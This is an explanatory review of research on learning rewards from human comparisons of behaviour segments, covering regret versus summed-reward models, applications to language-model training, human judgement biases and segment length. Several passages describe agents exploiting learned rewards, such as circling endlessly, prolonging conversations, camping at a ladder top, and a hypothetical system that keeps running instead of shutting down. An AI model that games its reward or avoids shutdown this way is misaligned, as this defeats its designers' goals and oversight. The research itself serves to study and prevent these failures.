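The test used 90 maps of three to ten cells. On 60 of them the best policy ended the episode, and on the other 30 it continued forever. The researchers fitted a reward model on each map for every combination of 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and answers with or without noise, for 1,080 runs in total. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and Knox and colleagues had predicted the better one in 73. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

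This is strong evidence about the direction of the differences, although the researchers arrived at the prediction by analysing 90 small maps, apparently the same ones. The prediction follows from simple arithmetic, so it depends less on the choice of maps than a purely statistical pattern would. The prediction is harder to use in practice, because a designer can list every loop on a ten-cell map but not in a large task, and the researchers had not worked out what makes the highest total positive or negative. They advise against relying on it to predict whether an agent will avoid or seek termination.

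### What absorbing-state steps correct

Padding with absorbing-state steps helps here too, for a slightly different reason than under summed reward. Suppose one segment shows the van driving from X to Y and then arriving, and another shows it arriving from Y and then spending one step in the absorbing state. Neither contains a mistake, so people who judge by regret call them a tie. If the padding step scores 0, the fit can reproduce the tie only by giving the move from X to Y a score of 0.

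Knox and colleagues tested this on 30 random maps with three-step segments. Padding moved the best scores closer to 0 at every dataset size, and the shift grew with more comparisons, but the scores never reached 0. Padding also greatly improved the agent that treated the scores as reward, with a significant gain at every size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The greedy agent performed about the same with and without padding. The caption and the table of loop predictions in the published version swap the two agents, but the accompanying text matches the directions reported here.

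Knox and colleagues raised any normalised return below −1 to −1, so the average scores understate the worst failures. They did this because a policy that never ends the episode can score −1,000 or −10,000 and would otherwise dominate the average.

Another way to correct the scores is to subtract each state's best score from all the scores in that state, which makes the best score 0. On the 90 small maps, this removed any difference between the two agents. The researchers still don't recommend it, because it is safe only if people judged by regret.

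### Acting on the scores directly

If the learned function is an advantage, the simplest approach is to act on it greedily. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest, so the agent needs no padding, normalisation or reinforcement learning. In the experiment with 100 maps, the greedy agent outperformed every version that used Q-learning. In a talk on the paper, Knox and colleagues asked whether to use the learned function as a reward and answered "No!", but added that doing so was less harmful than they had expected.

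The greedy approach fails if people were judging by summed reward, because the learned function is then a reward and a greedy agent looks only one step ahead. On the delivery map, moving onto a coin brings 0 and moving over empty road brings −1. A van next to a coin drives onto it, has to drive off, and then drives back on. The van reaches the destination only if it is next to it. Subtracting the best score in each state would not help, because the agent would still prefer the action with the highest immediate reward.

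| People judge by | Treat the scores as reward | Act greedily on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Works if the constant is right | Short-sighted |
| Regret | Works if the best score in every state is 0 | Works whatever the constant |

A designer who doesn't know how people judge can therefore reasonably hedge by including padded segments in the data and treating the scores as reward. If the designer has good reason to believe that people judge by regret, the greedy approach is better.

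An advantage also depends on the environment in which people gave their answers. Marklund and Van Roy's result that advantages can stand in for rewards assumes a fixed environment. Suppose roadworks close the last stretch between Y and the destination. The learned advantages still score the move from X to Y at 0 and the detour below 0, so the van drives into a dead end. With the true reward, it could plan a new route.

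### Another interpretation of language-model training

Developers trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 partly with the summed-reward model, treating each reply as a one-step segment. Training used only the current reply's score.

Knox and colleagues point out that this is odd if the score is a reward. In a multi-turn conversation, a reply affects what the user says next, and reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over the whole task. Counting only the current reply amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, a choice these developers did not explain.

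The oddity disappears if the score is an advantage. An advantage already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the best policy for the whole conversation. The training code stays the same and needs no discount factor.

For example, a user asks about a contract but doesn't say which country it is from. A guess is worth 1 to the user and ends the conversation. Asking for the country is worth 0 now but leads to an answer worth 3. Under the summed-reward model, people prefer the guess 73% of the time. If they judge by regret, the guess has an advantage of −2 and the question has an advantage of 0, so they prefer the question 88% of the time. A language model trained on these regret-based scores learns to ask, even though its training optimises only the score of the current reply.

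The whole reply is the action that matters here, because the user doesn't respond until it is complete. Language models generate the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often treat that process as a sequential task too.

Adding up the scores over a conversation would bring back the problem with loops. If good replies score +2, ten of them total 20 and three total 6, so the language model gains by prolonging the conversation. The problem is worse than in the delivery game because people compare only replies to the same prompt. A different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction or the choice between replies to that prompt, but these constants would affect a sum over several turns. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar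 term in step-by-step reasoning, which is harmless when each choice stands alone but carries over into later steps.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers still usually train on one reply at a time. The team also trained a counselling model on conversations with up to four of its replies, but used the mean of the reward model's scores instead of the sum. With a mean, adding a constant to every score gives the counselling model no reason to prolong the conversation.

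Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, provide some theoretical support for training on single replies. They score each reply by the total reward expected over the rest of the conversation if the current policy continues. They prove that if a new policy's replies score at least as well on average as the current policy's in every state, it does at least as well over whole conversations. If the score instead assumes the best possible continuation, one round of training gives an optimal policy. Their method outperformed single-turn and multi-turn baselines in six simulated negotiation settings. But they fitted the scores to the outcomes of logged conversations, so the results don't show that people's comparisons contain the same information.

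The main uncertainty is whether annotators give regret-based preferences, which Knox and colleagues call a hypothesis. Baldo and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on next-turn rewards improves the immediate reply but makes the conversation as a whole worse. This would not happen if the scores fully captured each reply's later effects. People may look ahead to some extent, which would make the scores a mixture of immediate reward and advantage.

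People may also judge behaviour by how well they expect the policy they are watching to do next, rather than by the best continuation. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume this in *SP3O*, arguing that people may not know the optimal policy. If people compare single actions this way, the scores reflect each action's value under the policy being watched. Choosing the highest-scoring reply then improves on that policy, as in Jiang and colleagues' proof, but doesn't necessarily give the best policy.

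### When the learned reward is a state's value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about a similar mistake. It considers a learned reward that mixes the true reward with state value, so the agent gets credit for being in a promising position.

The example has three states. In the *common state*, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. Leaving takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, where each step has a reward of −1 and the agent can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward, and from there it always returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the aim is the highest average reward per step.

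Suppose the terminal goal is worth 20 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 time in 15. Only differences between state values matter in an endless task, so we can set the common state's value to 0.

| Reward used for training | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average if always moving on | Average if staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
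| 85% true reward, 15% value | 0 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| State value | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

With only 15% of value in the mixture, the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal forever. Its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. The tipping point in this example is about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed share of value, however small, if the terminal goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

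They also show how ordinary reward learning can produce this result. Suppose people compare bootstrapped returns, every pair shows two single steps from the same state, and the algorithm fits a reward to each state with the summed-reward model. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the state value plus a constant. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal even if the terminal goal is worth only 1.08 instead of 20.

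Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that if people want a system to shut down, and it gets reward for steps towards shutting down, it may keep running to collect more of that reward. The shutdown example is hypothetical, and their proofs about severe misalignment cover only the three-state task. They acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

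The two papers differ in several assumptions:

| | Knox and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People compare | Regret | Bootstrapped returns |
| The algorithm scores | Each action in each state | Each state |
| Start states | Chosen at random | The same within each pair |
| Task | Episodes that can end, no discounting | Endless, judged by average reward |
| Fitted function | Optimal advantage | State value |
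| Effect of a perfect fit, apart from the constant | Harmless if the best scores are 0 | Can produce the worst policy |

Whether the algorithm scores actions or only states matters more here than how people judge. At the instrumental goal, where the starts are aligned and the results are predictable, people prefer moving on to staying 89% of the time, whether they compare regret or bootstrapped returns. An algorithm that scores actions can fit this preference by assigning an advantage of 0 to moving on and −2.12 to staying, so that staying loses reward at every step. An algorithm that scores only states has to fit it through differences between the states' scores. It correctly learns that the terminal goal is 2.12 better than the instrumental goal, but it also learns that the instrumental goal is 16.76 better than the common state. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal, because moving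 on would soon take it back to the common state.

Scoring actions is only a partial safeguard. If both segments in every pair start from the same state, the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each state, as with prompts. A large enough constant at the instrumental goal would again let a policy gain reward by staying there. Comparisons between segments that start in different states can link these constants, leaving only one undetermined for the whole task, provided people judge such pairs by regret.

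## What people's comparisons of segments depend on

A designer choosing between the summed-reward and regret models needs to know what people respond to when they compare two clips. The delivery game provides the most direct evidence, because Knox and colleagues also collected answers from people who had learned its true rewards.

### The delivery-game dataset

The researchers recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first played on practice maps, where the instructions gave the rewards in dollars and told them to make as much money as possible. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments from one ten-by-ten map. For each pair, they could choose either segment, answer "same" or answer "can't tell". The researchers removed pairs marked "can't tell" from the data.

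The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules, and 35 more who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Such strict filtering selects unusually careful participants, but it doesn't obviously favour either model, since hitting a sheep is very bad under both.

The choice of pairs probably affects the results more. For the first round, the researchers listed nearly 30 million possible pairs and sampled them to cover a range of differences in partial return and state value. They deliberately included many pairs where summed reward and regret favour different segments. These pairs make it easier to tell the models apart, but the gap between the models would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. The second round added the pairs designed to help the summed-reward model.

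### What the answers depended on

Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and test how well these predicted the answers. They measured average cross-entropy loss on answers held out from the fitting. The summed-reward and regret models could adjust only the overall scale of the rewards. A third model, the free weighting, could give any weights to the start state's value, the partial return and the end state's value. The table shows the weights scaled so that the largest is 1.

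| Preference model | Loss | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.573 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free weighting | 0.548 | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

People gave where a segment ended almost as much weight as the reward it earned. They also adjusted for where it started, but only about half as much as regret requires. Summed reward achieved about half of the free weighting's improvement over guessing, and regret achieved about 83%.

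A separate check gave the same result. People tended to prefer the segment with the better change in state value, both among pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 and among pairs where the difference was exactly 2. The correlation was about 0.3 in both groups. Summed reward cannot explain this, because every pair in a group had the same difference in partial return.

None of the models predicts individual answers well. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 58% would have roughly the same loss, 0.548. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these models, but people were also much less consistent than the unscaled formula implies. Before scaling, the free weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. If two segments start and end in equally good places and one earns 2 more reward, people would choose it 66% of the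 time under these weights, compared with 88% under the formula with the true rewards.

Knox and colleagues also gave all three models an allowance for random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, and fitted its size to the data. This didn't reduce any of the losses, possibly because the filtering had already removed the careless participants.

The start weight matters most when segments begin in very different places. In the earlier example, segment A moved away from a nearby goal and segment B moved towards a distant one. If all three models give partial return a weight of 0.34, regret predicts that people choose B 80% of the time, and bootstrapped return predicts that they choose A 80% of the time. The free weighting has a start weight of −0.53, about halfway between 0 for bootstrapped return and −1 for regret, and predicts that people choose B 54% of the time.

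Aligned starts remove this disagreement. The remaining weights, 1.0 and 0.94, are close to those of both regret and bootstrapped return. A designer who uses aligned starts therefore avoids the part of the regret model that fits people's comparisons worst.

These weights come from a single map with deterministic moves, and they may depend on the length of the segments. Three moves usually cost a few dollars, while reaching the destination is worth $50, so a segment matters mostly for where it leads. A longer segment would contain more of the outcome.

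The researchers also taught the participants what every move was worth, which nobody can do when the reward is unknown. Summed reward still fitted the participants' comparisons worse, even though this teaching might have encouraged them to add up the dollars they saw. But they had also practised driving to the destination for money, which may have taught them to look ahead.

### Rewards learned from large and small samples

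The researchers next tested whether the model that better described people's answers also led to better driving. They split the answers at random into equal parts, learned a reward from each part with each model, and measured how well the resulting policy drove under the true rewards.

When each part had about 181 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model gave a slightly higher return in all but three of these parts. With about 90, 36 or 18 answers per part, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in return was statistically significant in the splits into 5, 10, 20 and 50 parts, but not in the split into 100 parts, where each part had about 18 answers.

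Summed reward depends on the padded pairs to succeed on large samples. Without them, its return fell to −12.7. Regret's main advantage here is therefore that it needs fewer answers and no padded pairs.

The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true rewards. The regret model did better than the summed-reward model with about 36, 90 or 362 answers, and at 90 and 362 the summed-reward model fell short of near-optimal driving about twice as often. The two models performed similarly with 18, 181, 906 or all 1,812 answers. Because regret's advantage appeared at some sample sizes and not at others, it is only modest evidence that the regret model learns rewards that transfer better.

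Regret also matched or outperformed bootstrapped return at every sample size on the original map, even though people gave the start value only half the weight that regret assumes. But in simulations on 100 random maps, a learner that assumed regret when answers were based on summed reward did worse than a learner that assumed summed reward when answers were based on regret.

### Changing how people judge

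If people's judgements don't fit the preference model, a designer can change the model or try to change the judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports five experiments on changing the judgements, most of them in the same delivery game. In each, some participants received an intervention that steered them towards a target model, and a control group did not.

The table shows how often people chose the segment that the target model ranks higher. The last column compares the rewards learned from the two groups' answers when the algorithm assumes the target model. "Better" means the steered group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often.

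| Intervention | Target | Control group | Steered group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on screen | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Show the quantity on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train people in the same game | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Train people in the same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train people, then switch games | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
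| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Change the question, random moves | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Change the question, random moves | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. No one was told to use the numbers, but the judgements of both groups that saw them moved strongly towards the quantity shown. This shows that people's judgements can change a great deal, but the method is impractical because it requires knowing the reward in advance.

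The effect on the learned reward is harder to interpret. A second round, with groups of 25, 22 and 8 people, added pairs in which one segment ended early. These pairs made up 46% of the answers from the group that saw partial returns, but only 21% of the control group's. The summed-reward model needs such pairs to determine the constant, so some of its improvement may come from the larger share of these pairs rather than from how people judged them.

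**Training.** The second experiment had ten people per group, recruited through Prolific, another online platform. Each group saw the same 500 pairs with aligned starts. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the partial return. Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the bootstrapped return and, with aligned starts, ranks segments in the same order as regret. Both groups practised with feedback and were then asked directly for the quantity they had learned, so the results combine the effects of the training and the question's wording.

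Training worked for both targets. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.2 for summed reward and 6.3 for regret, which suggests that summed reward felt less natural. But the groups may not have been fully comparable, because the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the summed-reward group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

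The summed-reward group's answers fitted the model much better, yet led to a worse learned reward. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few pairs in which one segment ended early. When they added 50 simulated answers about such pairs, the summed-reward model did better on every group's data. Answers that fit the model better therefore can't make up for information missing from the segments. The researchers conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their result for the summed-reward group is an exception.

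**Switching games.** In a third experiment, people trained in the delivery game and then compared segments from a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret had no measurable effect on the answers. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, since people who had learned regret found it harder to focus, but their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 in the summed-reward group. The researchers also suggest that there was little room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time.

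The easiest intervention is to change the question. A control group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third group of nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved people significantly towards judging by summed reward, but asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only by the events in a clip resembles the question about immediate outcomes. The result suggests that such an instruction helps, but that many people still won't judge by summed reward.

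The last experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. With these tunnels, regret differs from change in expected return, which gives a segment credit for good luck. Neither question moved people's answers significantly towards the model it was designed to favour. The researchers designed "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favour change in expected return, but it made the answers fit regret significantly better. The control group's answers matched the two models about equally often, so it remains unclear whether people reward good decisions or good luck.

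The statistical tests treat hundreds of answers as separate observations, although most of the experiments had only nine or ten people per group. One or two people with unusual habits could noticeably change a group's result. The researchers judged the effects on the learned rewards from performance curves, without statistical tests. This may help explain why rewards seemed to improve in cases where people's answers had not moved towards the target.

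In all four experiments with deterministic moves, regret matched more of the control groups' answers than summed reward did. However, three of these experiments used aligned starts, so bootstrapped return would match the same answers as regret. These three confirm that people look beyond the rewards in a segment, but not that they subtract the value of its starting state.

### Whether people add up time

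All these models assume that every step contributes to the judgement, but psychologists have found that people often give little weight to how long an experience lasts.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice (*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, 1993). The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one. In a second version, without the continuous discomfort ratings used in the first, 24 of 37 did so.

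Someone who adds up discomfort should never make this choice, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the *peak-end rule*, that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst and last moments. The worst moments were about equally bad in both trials, but the long trial ended better. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 were almost evenly split, as the rule predicts.

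In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use the term *duration neglect* for cases where the length of an experience has little or no effect of its own on how people judge it afterwards. They showed 32 people short film clips and versions about three times as long. The pleasant clips had an average rating of 50 out of 100 in the short versions and 53 in the long ones. In a second study, 96 people ranked the clips, and duration mattered even less when they ranked them from memory.

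In preference-based learning, people judge what happens to an agent rather than to themselves, but observers judge experiences similarly to the people who have them. In a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, people saw discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it added five minutes of discomfort. The worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration explained only 3% more.

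These findings matter most when the compared segments have different lengths. Suppose segment A is three moves over brick, each with a reward of −2, and segment B is the same three moves followed by two over plain road, each with a reward of −1. The rewards sum to −6 for A and −8 for B, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose B 12% of the time. If people instead average the worst and last rewards, A scores −2 and B scores −1.5, and the logistic formula predicts that they choose B 62% of the time.

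An algorithm that assumes preferences depend on summed reward has to attribute this preference to the two extra moves. It therefore gives each move over plain road a reward of +0.25, although the true reward is −1. The van can then gain learned reward by circling endlessly.

The same calculation for the cold-water experiment gives the extra 30 seconds in painful water a positive total reward of about +0.79. With this value, the natural logarithm of 22/10, the summed-reward model predicts that 22 of 32 people choose the long trial. Comparisons of unequal segments can therefore give the constant the wrong sign if people judge by the peak-end rule.

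Comparing segments of equal length avoids this problem, but not every effect of the rule. If people weight all the steps equally when averaging, the average is the sum divided by a fixed number, so the summed-reward model still fits after rescaling. If they consider only the worst and last moments, the other steps don't affect the comparison, and the algorithm may learn the wrong rewards for them. An improving trend can also make a segment look better, as Kahneman and colleagues note from other studies.

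The peak-end rule concerns how pleasant the last moment is, while end value, which had a high weight in the delivery game, concerns what the agent can still achieve afterwards. A van one move from its destination has a high end value even if its last move was over brick. The game's three-step segments with visible dollar costs were not designed to separate the two explanations, and some people may have liked a segment simply because it seemed to end well.

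It is uncertain how strongly duration neglect affects comparisons of short clips. In the duration-neglect experiments, people mostly judged how a past experience had felt. Participants in the delivery game, by contrast, could see both paths and had learned that every move costs money. The summed-reward model learned near-optimal driving from their answers to the padded pairs, so the participants probably didn't ignore the extra moves.

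Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that people always neglect duration. In the cold-water experiment, 17 of the 32 students correctly reported that the long trial had lasted longer, but many didn't use this knowledge when choosing. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. A designer who needs people to compare segments of different lengths could therefore show the segments side by side and point out the extra steps, which would make the choice more like the one between the towel and more time in the water.

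## How segment length changes what is learned

Comparing segments of equal length avoids the trouble people have with adding up time, but the designer still has to choose the length. That choice affects what can be learned from the answers and how many answers a person can give in an hour.

### Single steps and the discount factor

Knox and colleagues point out that, under the summed-reward model, the discount factor γ does not affect predicted preferences between single steps. It can still change which behaviour is best.

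Suppose one exit is a single move away and gives a reward of 10, another is three moves away and gives a reward of 12, and all other moves give zero reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far exit is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so the agent should take the near one. With a factor of 0.99, the far exit is worth 11.76, so the agent should take that one instead. Comparisons of single steps look the same under both discount factors, because people prefer the step with reward 12 in 88% of its comparisons with the step with reward 10.

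Longer segments can show how much people discount, because the same event can happen early in one segment and late in another. Suppose a pickup is worth 2 and every other move is worth 0. One three-step segment has the pickup on its first move and the other has it on its third. People who don't discount choose the early pickup half the time. They choose it 59% of the time if their discount factor γ is 0.9, and 82% if it is 0.5. An algorithm can use this information only if it fits γ along with the rewards.

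When people compare single steps, the designer has to get the discount factor from something other than the comparisons. Chatbot developers implicitly use a factor of 0 when they train on one reply at a time. If people judge replies by summed reward, developers can't tell from comparisons of single replies whether 0 is the right value.

### A detour that short segments cannot price

Short segments can also fail to show whether a trade-off is worthwhile. Knox and colleagues prove this with a small task in which the agent can fail immediately or take a detour to a harmless ending. Suppose failing has a reward of −4 and the detour takes two ordinary steps. The agent should take the detour if each ordinary step has a reward of −1, for a total of −2, but should fail immediately if each step has a reward of −3, for a total of −6.

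Suppose people answer without noise, so they always choose the segment with the larger sum. When they compare single steps, they prefer an ordinary step to the failure whether the failure is worth −1 or −3, and they call two ordinary steps a tie. Their answers are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them whether to take the detour.

Two-step segments would solve this problem, because one of them can hold the whole detour. The other would hold the failure and one step of padding. But Knox and colleagues show that a longer detour brings the problem back for any fixed segment length. If segments have L steps, the detour has L + 1. The answers stay the same as long as L ordinary steps add up to more than −4, but the detour is a mistake once L + 1 of them add up to less than −4. (The paper prints a different inequality, but this is the condition that the argument needs.)

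| Segment length | Length of detour | Step rewards that make the detour a mistake without changing any answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Between −4 and −2 |
| 2 | 3 | Between −2 and −1.33 |
| 3 | 4 | Between −1.33 and −1 |
| 10 | 11 | Between −0.40 and −0.36 |

The range narrows as segments get longer, but it never shrinks to zero. However, the proof needs a different task for each segment length. In any one task, segments long enough to contain the whole detour show whether it is worth taking.

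People's answers are noisy, and the noise helps show how large the difference in reward is. Under the logistic formula, people prefer an ordinary step to the failure 95% of the time if the step is worth −1, and 73% of the time if it is worth −3. Single-step comparisons can therefore distinguish the two cases, as long as something else fixes the constant that equal-length comparisons cannot determine.

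This only works if the noise matches the formula's assumptions. Suppose the failure's reward is fixed at −4 and an ordinary step is worth −1, but one answer in five is random. People then choose the ordinary step over the failure only 86% of the time. An algorithm that doesn't account for random answers learns a reward of about −2.2 for an ordinary step. The two-step detour then totals about −4.3, which is worse than −4, so the agent chooses to fail. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such precisely structured noise an "undesirable crutch".

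### What longer segments gain and cost

A longer segment shows more events and more of their consequences. In the earlier example of a car heading for a brick wall, a slightly longer clip would have included the crash, and the summed-reward model would have counted it. Knox and colleagues also suggest that longer segments contain more unusual combinations of events, so a new answer is less likely to repeat what the data already show.

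The disadvantage of longer segments is that each answer covers more steps. A person who watches 6,000 steps can compare 3,000 pairs of single steps, 1,000 pairs of three-step segments or 150 pairs of twenty-step segments. Each pair gives one answer. With twenty-step segments, the algorithm has to work out which of the 40 steps were responsible for that answer.

Besides watching the clips, people need time to take in each pair and respond. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported that comparing short clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states, and that the answers about clips were significantly more helpful. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds for an average pair of clips, or 720 to 1,200 answers an hour.

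Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Riad Akrour and colleagues, whose earlier work used whole trajectories, but needed less than ten times as much human time. The two groups studied different tasks, so clip length alone doesn't explain the difference. If people need a few seconds to answer anyway, cutting a one-second clip to a single frame saves very little time.

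### Segments that look the same

Two very short segments often show no difference for people to judge. In Atari games where points are rare, Christiano and colleagues found it relatively common for neither clip to contain any reward, and their simulated judge labelled those pairs as ties. They note that ties never made up a large majority of the data because the comparisons used clips instead of single states.

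When rewards are rare, longer segments produce fewer ties. If each step independently has a 1-in-50 chance of a reward, two single steps both lack a reward 96% of the time, while two 25-step clips both lack one only 36% of the time. Ties still show that two segments are about equally good, but a dataset made up almost entirely of ties provides little information about the rare events that matter.

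People may also miss real differences. Suppose a person notices a difference only if the two sums are at least 2 apart. One move over plain road and one over brick differ by 1, so the person calls them the same and the algorithm learns equal rewards for the two surfaces. Three moves over each surface differ by 3, so the person can see that brick is worse.

A "can't tell" button reduces this error because researchers usually discard those answers, but the time people spent watching those segments is wasted. Knox and colleagues kept data from 50 people, who had each seen 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments, or 2,000 to 2,500 pairs in total. The final dataset has 1,812 answers. If "can't tell" accounts for all the missing answers, people chose it for between 9% and 28% of pairs, even though they had practised the game and knew its rewards.

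Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, consider one-step segments too short to judge reliably because they show too little context. This is a practical opinion, not a finding, since a program rather than people supplied the answers in their experiments on segment length.

### Lengths from 1 to 20 with a simulated judge

Knox and colleagues tested segment length on 30 random delivery maps. They used segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 random moves, and datasets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons. As in their main experiment, each preference model labelled the segments and then learned from its own labels.

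For each dataset size, they ranked the segment lengths by how many maps led to near-optimal driving. They then calculated the rank correlation between length and success, which is 1 if longer segments always did better, 0 if there was no relationship and −1 if longer segments always did worse. The table gives the average correlation over the seven dataset sizes.

| Judge and learner use | Noise in answers | Average rank correlation | p-value |
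|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | No | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Summed reward | Yes | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | No | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 | 0.016 |

Longer segments clearly helped the summed-reward model, especially when answers had no noise. For the regret model, the correlation with segment length was significant only with noise, and even then the researchers could not see the effect in their plots and concluded that it was minor. A rank correlation measures how consistently longer segments did better, not by how much. With seven dataset sizes, 0.016 is the lowest p-value this test can give, and it means only that all seven correlations were positive.

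The gap between the two preference models shrank as segments got longer. Without noise, regret did better at most lengths, but the models performed similarly at 20 steps, where summed reward was sometimes slightly ahead. One likely reason is that a van making 20 random moves often reaches an ending. The summed-reward model then gets more pairs with different numbers of real steps, which help determine the constant. Endings also have a state value of zero, which removes one difference between regret and summed reward.

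This experiment used the same number of comparisons for every segment length, so the judge saw more video when segments were longer. In a thousand comparisons, the judge sees 40,000 steps with 20-step segments and 2,000 with single steps. The results therefore show that a longer segment can make each answer more useful, but they don't show that it makes better use of a person's time. The learner also had an easy credit-assignment problem, because it only had to find the weights of six known features.

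### A judge who estimates what comes next

Assmus and colleagues held the amount of video fixed when they analysed segment length for SP3O, their method for training a policy directly from segment comparisons. They assume that people add up the discounted rewards in a segment of L steps, except for the last step, and then add an estimate of what follows:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂

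Here Q̂ is the judge's estimate of the return from the last action onwards if the policy being watched continues. The score resembles the bootstrapped return but uses the current policy's value instead of the best policy's. The estimate can be wrong by up to ν in either direction.

SP3O shows each pair of segments to several judges and uses the share who prefer one segment to estimate the difference in score. For example, if 44 out of 50 judges prefer segment A, the estimated difference is 2, because logistic(2) is about 0.88. The method then makes the actions in the better segment more likely. The two segments don't have to start in the same state. Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the segments come from the policy being improved, this approach changes the policy in the same direction as using whole episodes would.

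To study the effect of length, they consider how accurately segments can measure a policy's value. If the judges see N steps in total and every reward is between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

[1 / (1 − γ)] · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

The first term is sampling error. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the largest possible return, and N / 2L is the number of pairs, so longer segments mean fewer pairs and a larger error. A larger N reduces this term, while a smaller δ, which requires more certainty, increases it.

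The second term comes from the judge's mistakes about the future. With single steps, the judge must estimate the entire return, so the full error ν remains no matter how many answers the algorithm collects. A longer segment shows the judge more of the actual rewards and discounts the estimate more heavily. If the judge predicted the future perfectly, ν would be 0 and single steps would give the lowest bound.

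For example, suppose γ is 0.9, ν is 2 and δ is 0.05. With this γ, the largest possible return is 10. The table shows the error bound for two amounts of video.

| Segment length | 10,000 steps shown | 100,000 steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 1.72 | 0.54 |

With ten times as much video, the best length in the table rises from 20 to 40, because sampling error matters less and the judge's error matters more. The bound assumes that the algorithm can observe the scores directly, but in practice it has to infer them from noisy choices. The bound also ignores the variance added when SP3O reuses segments from an older version of the policy.

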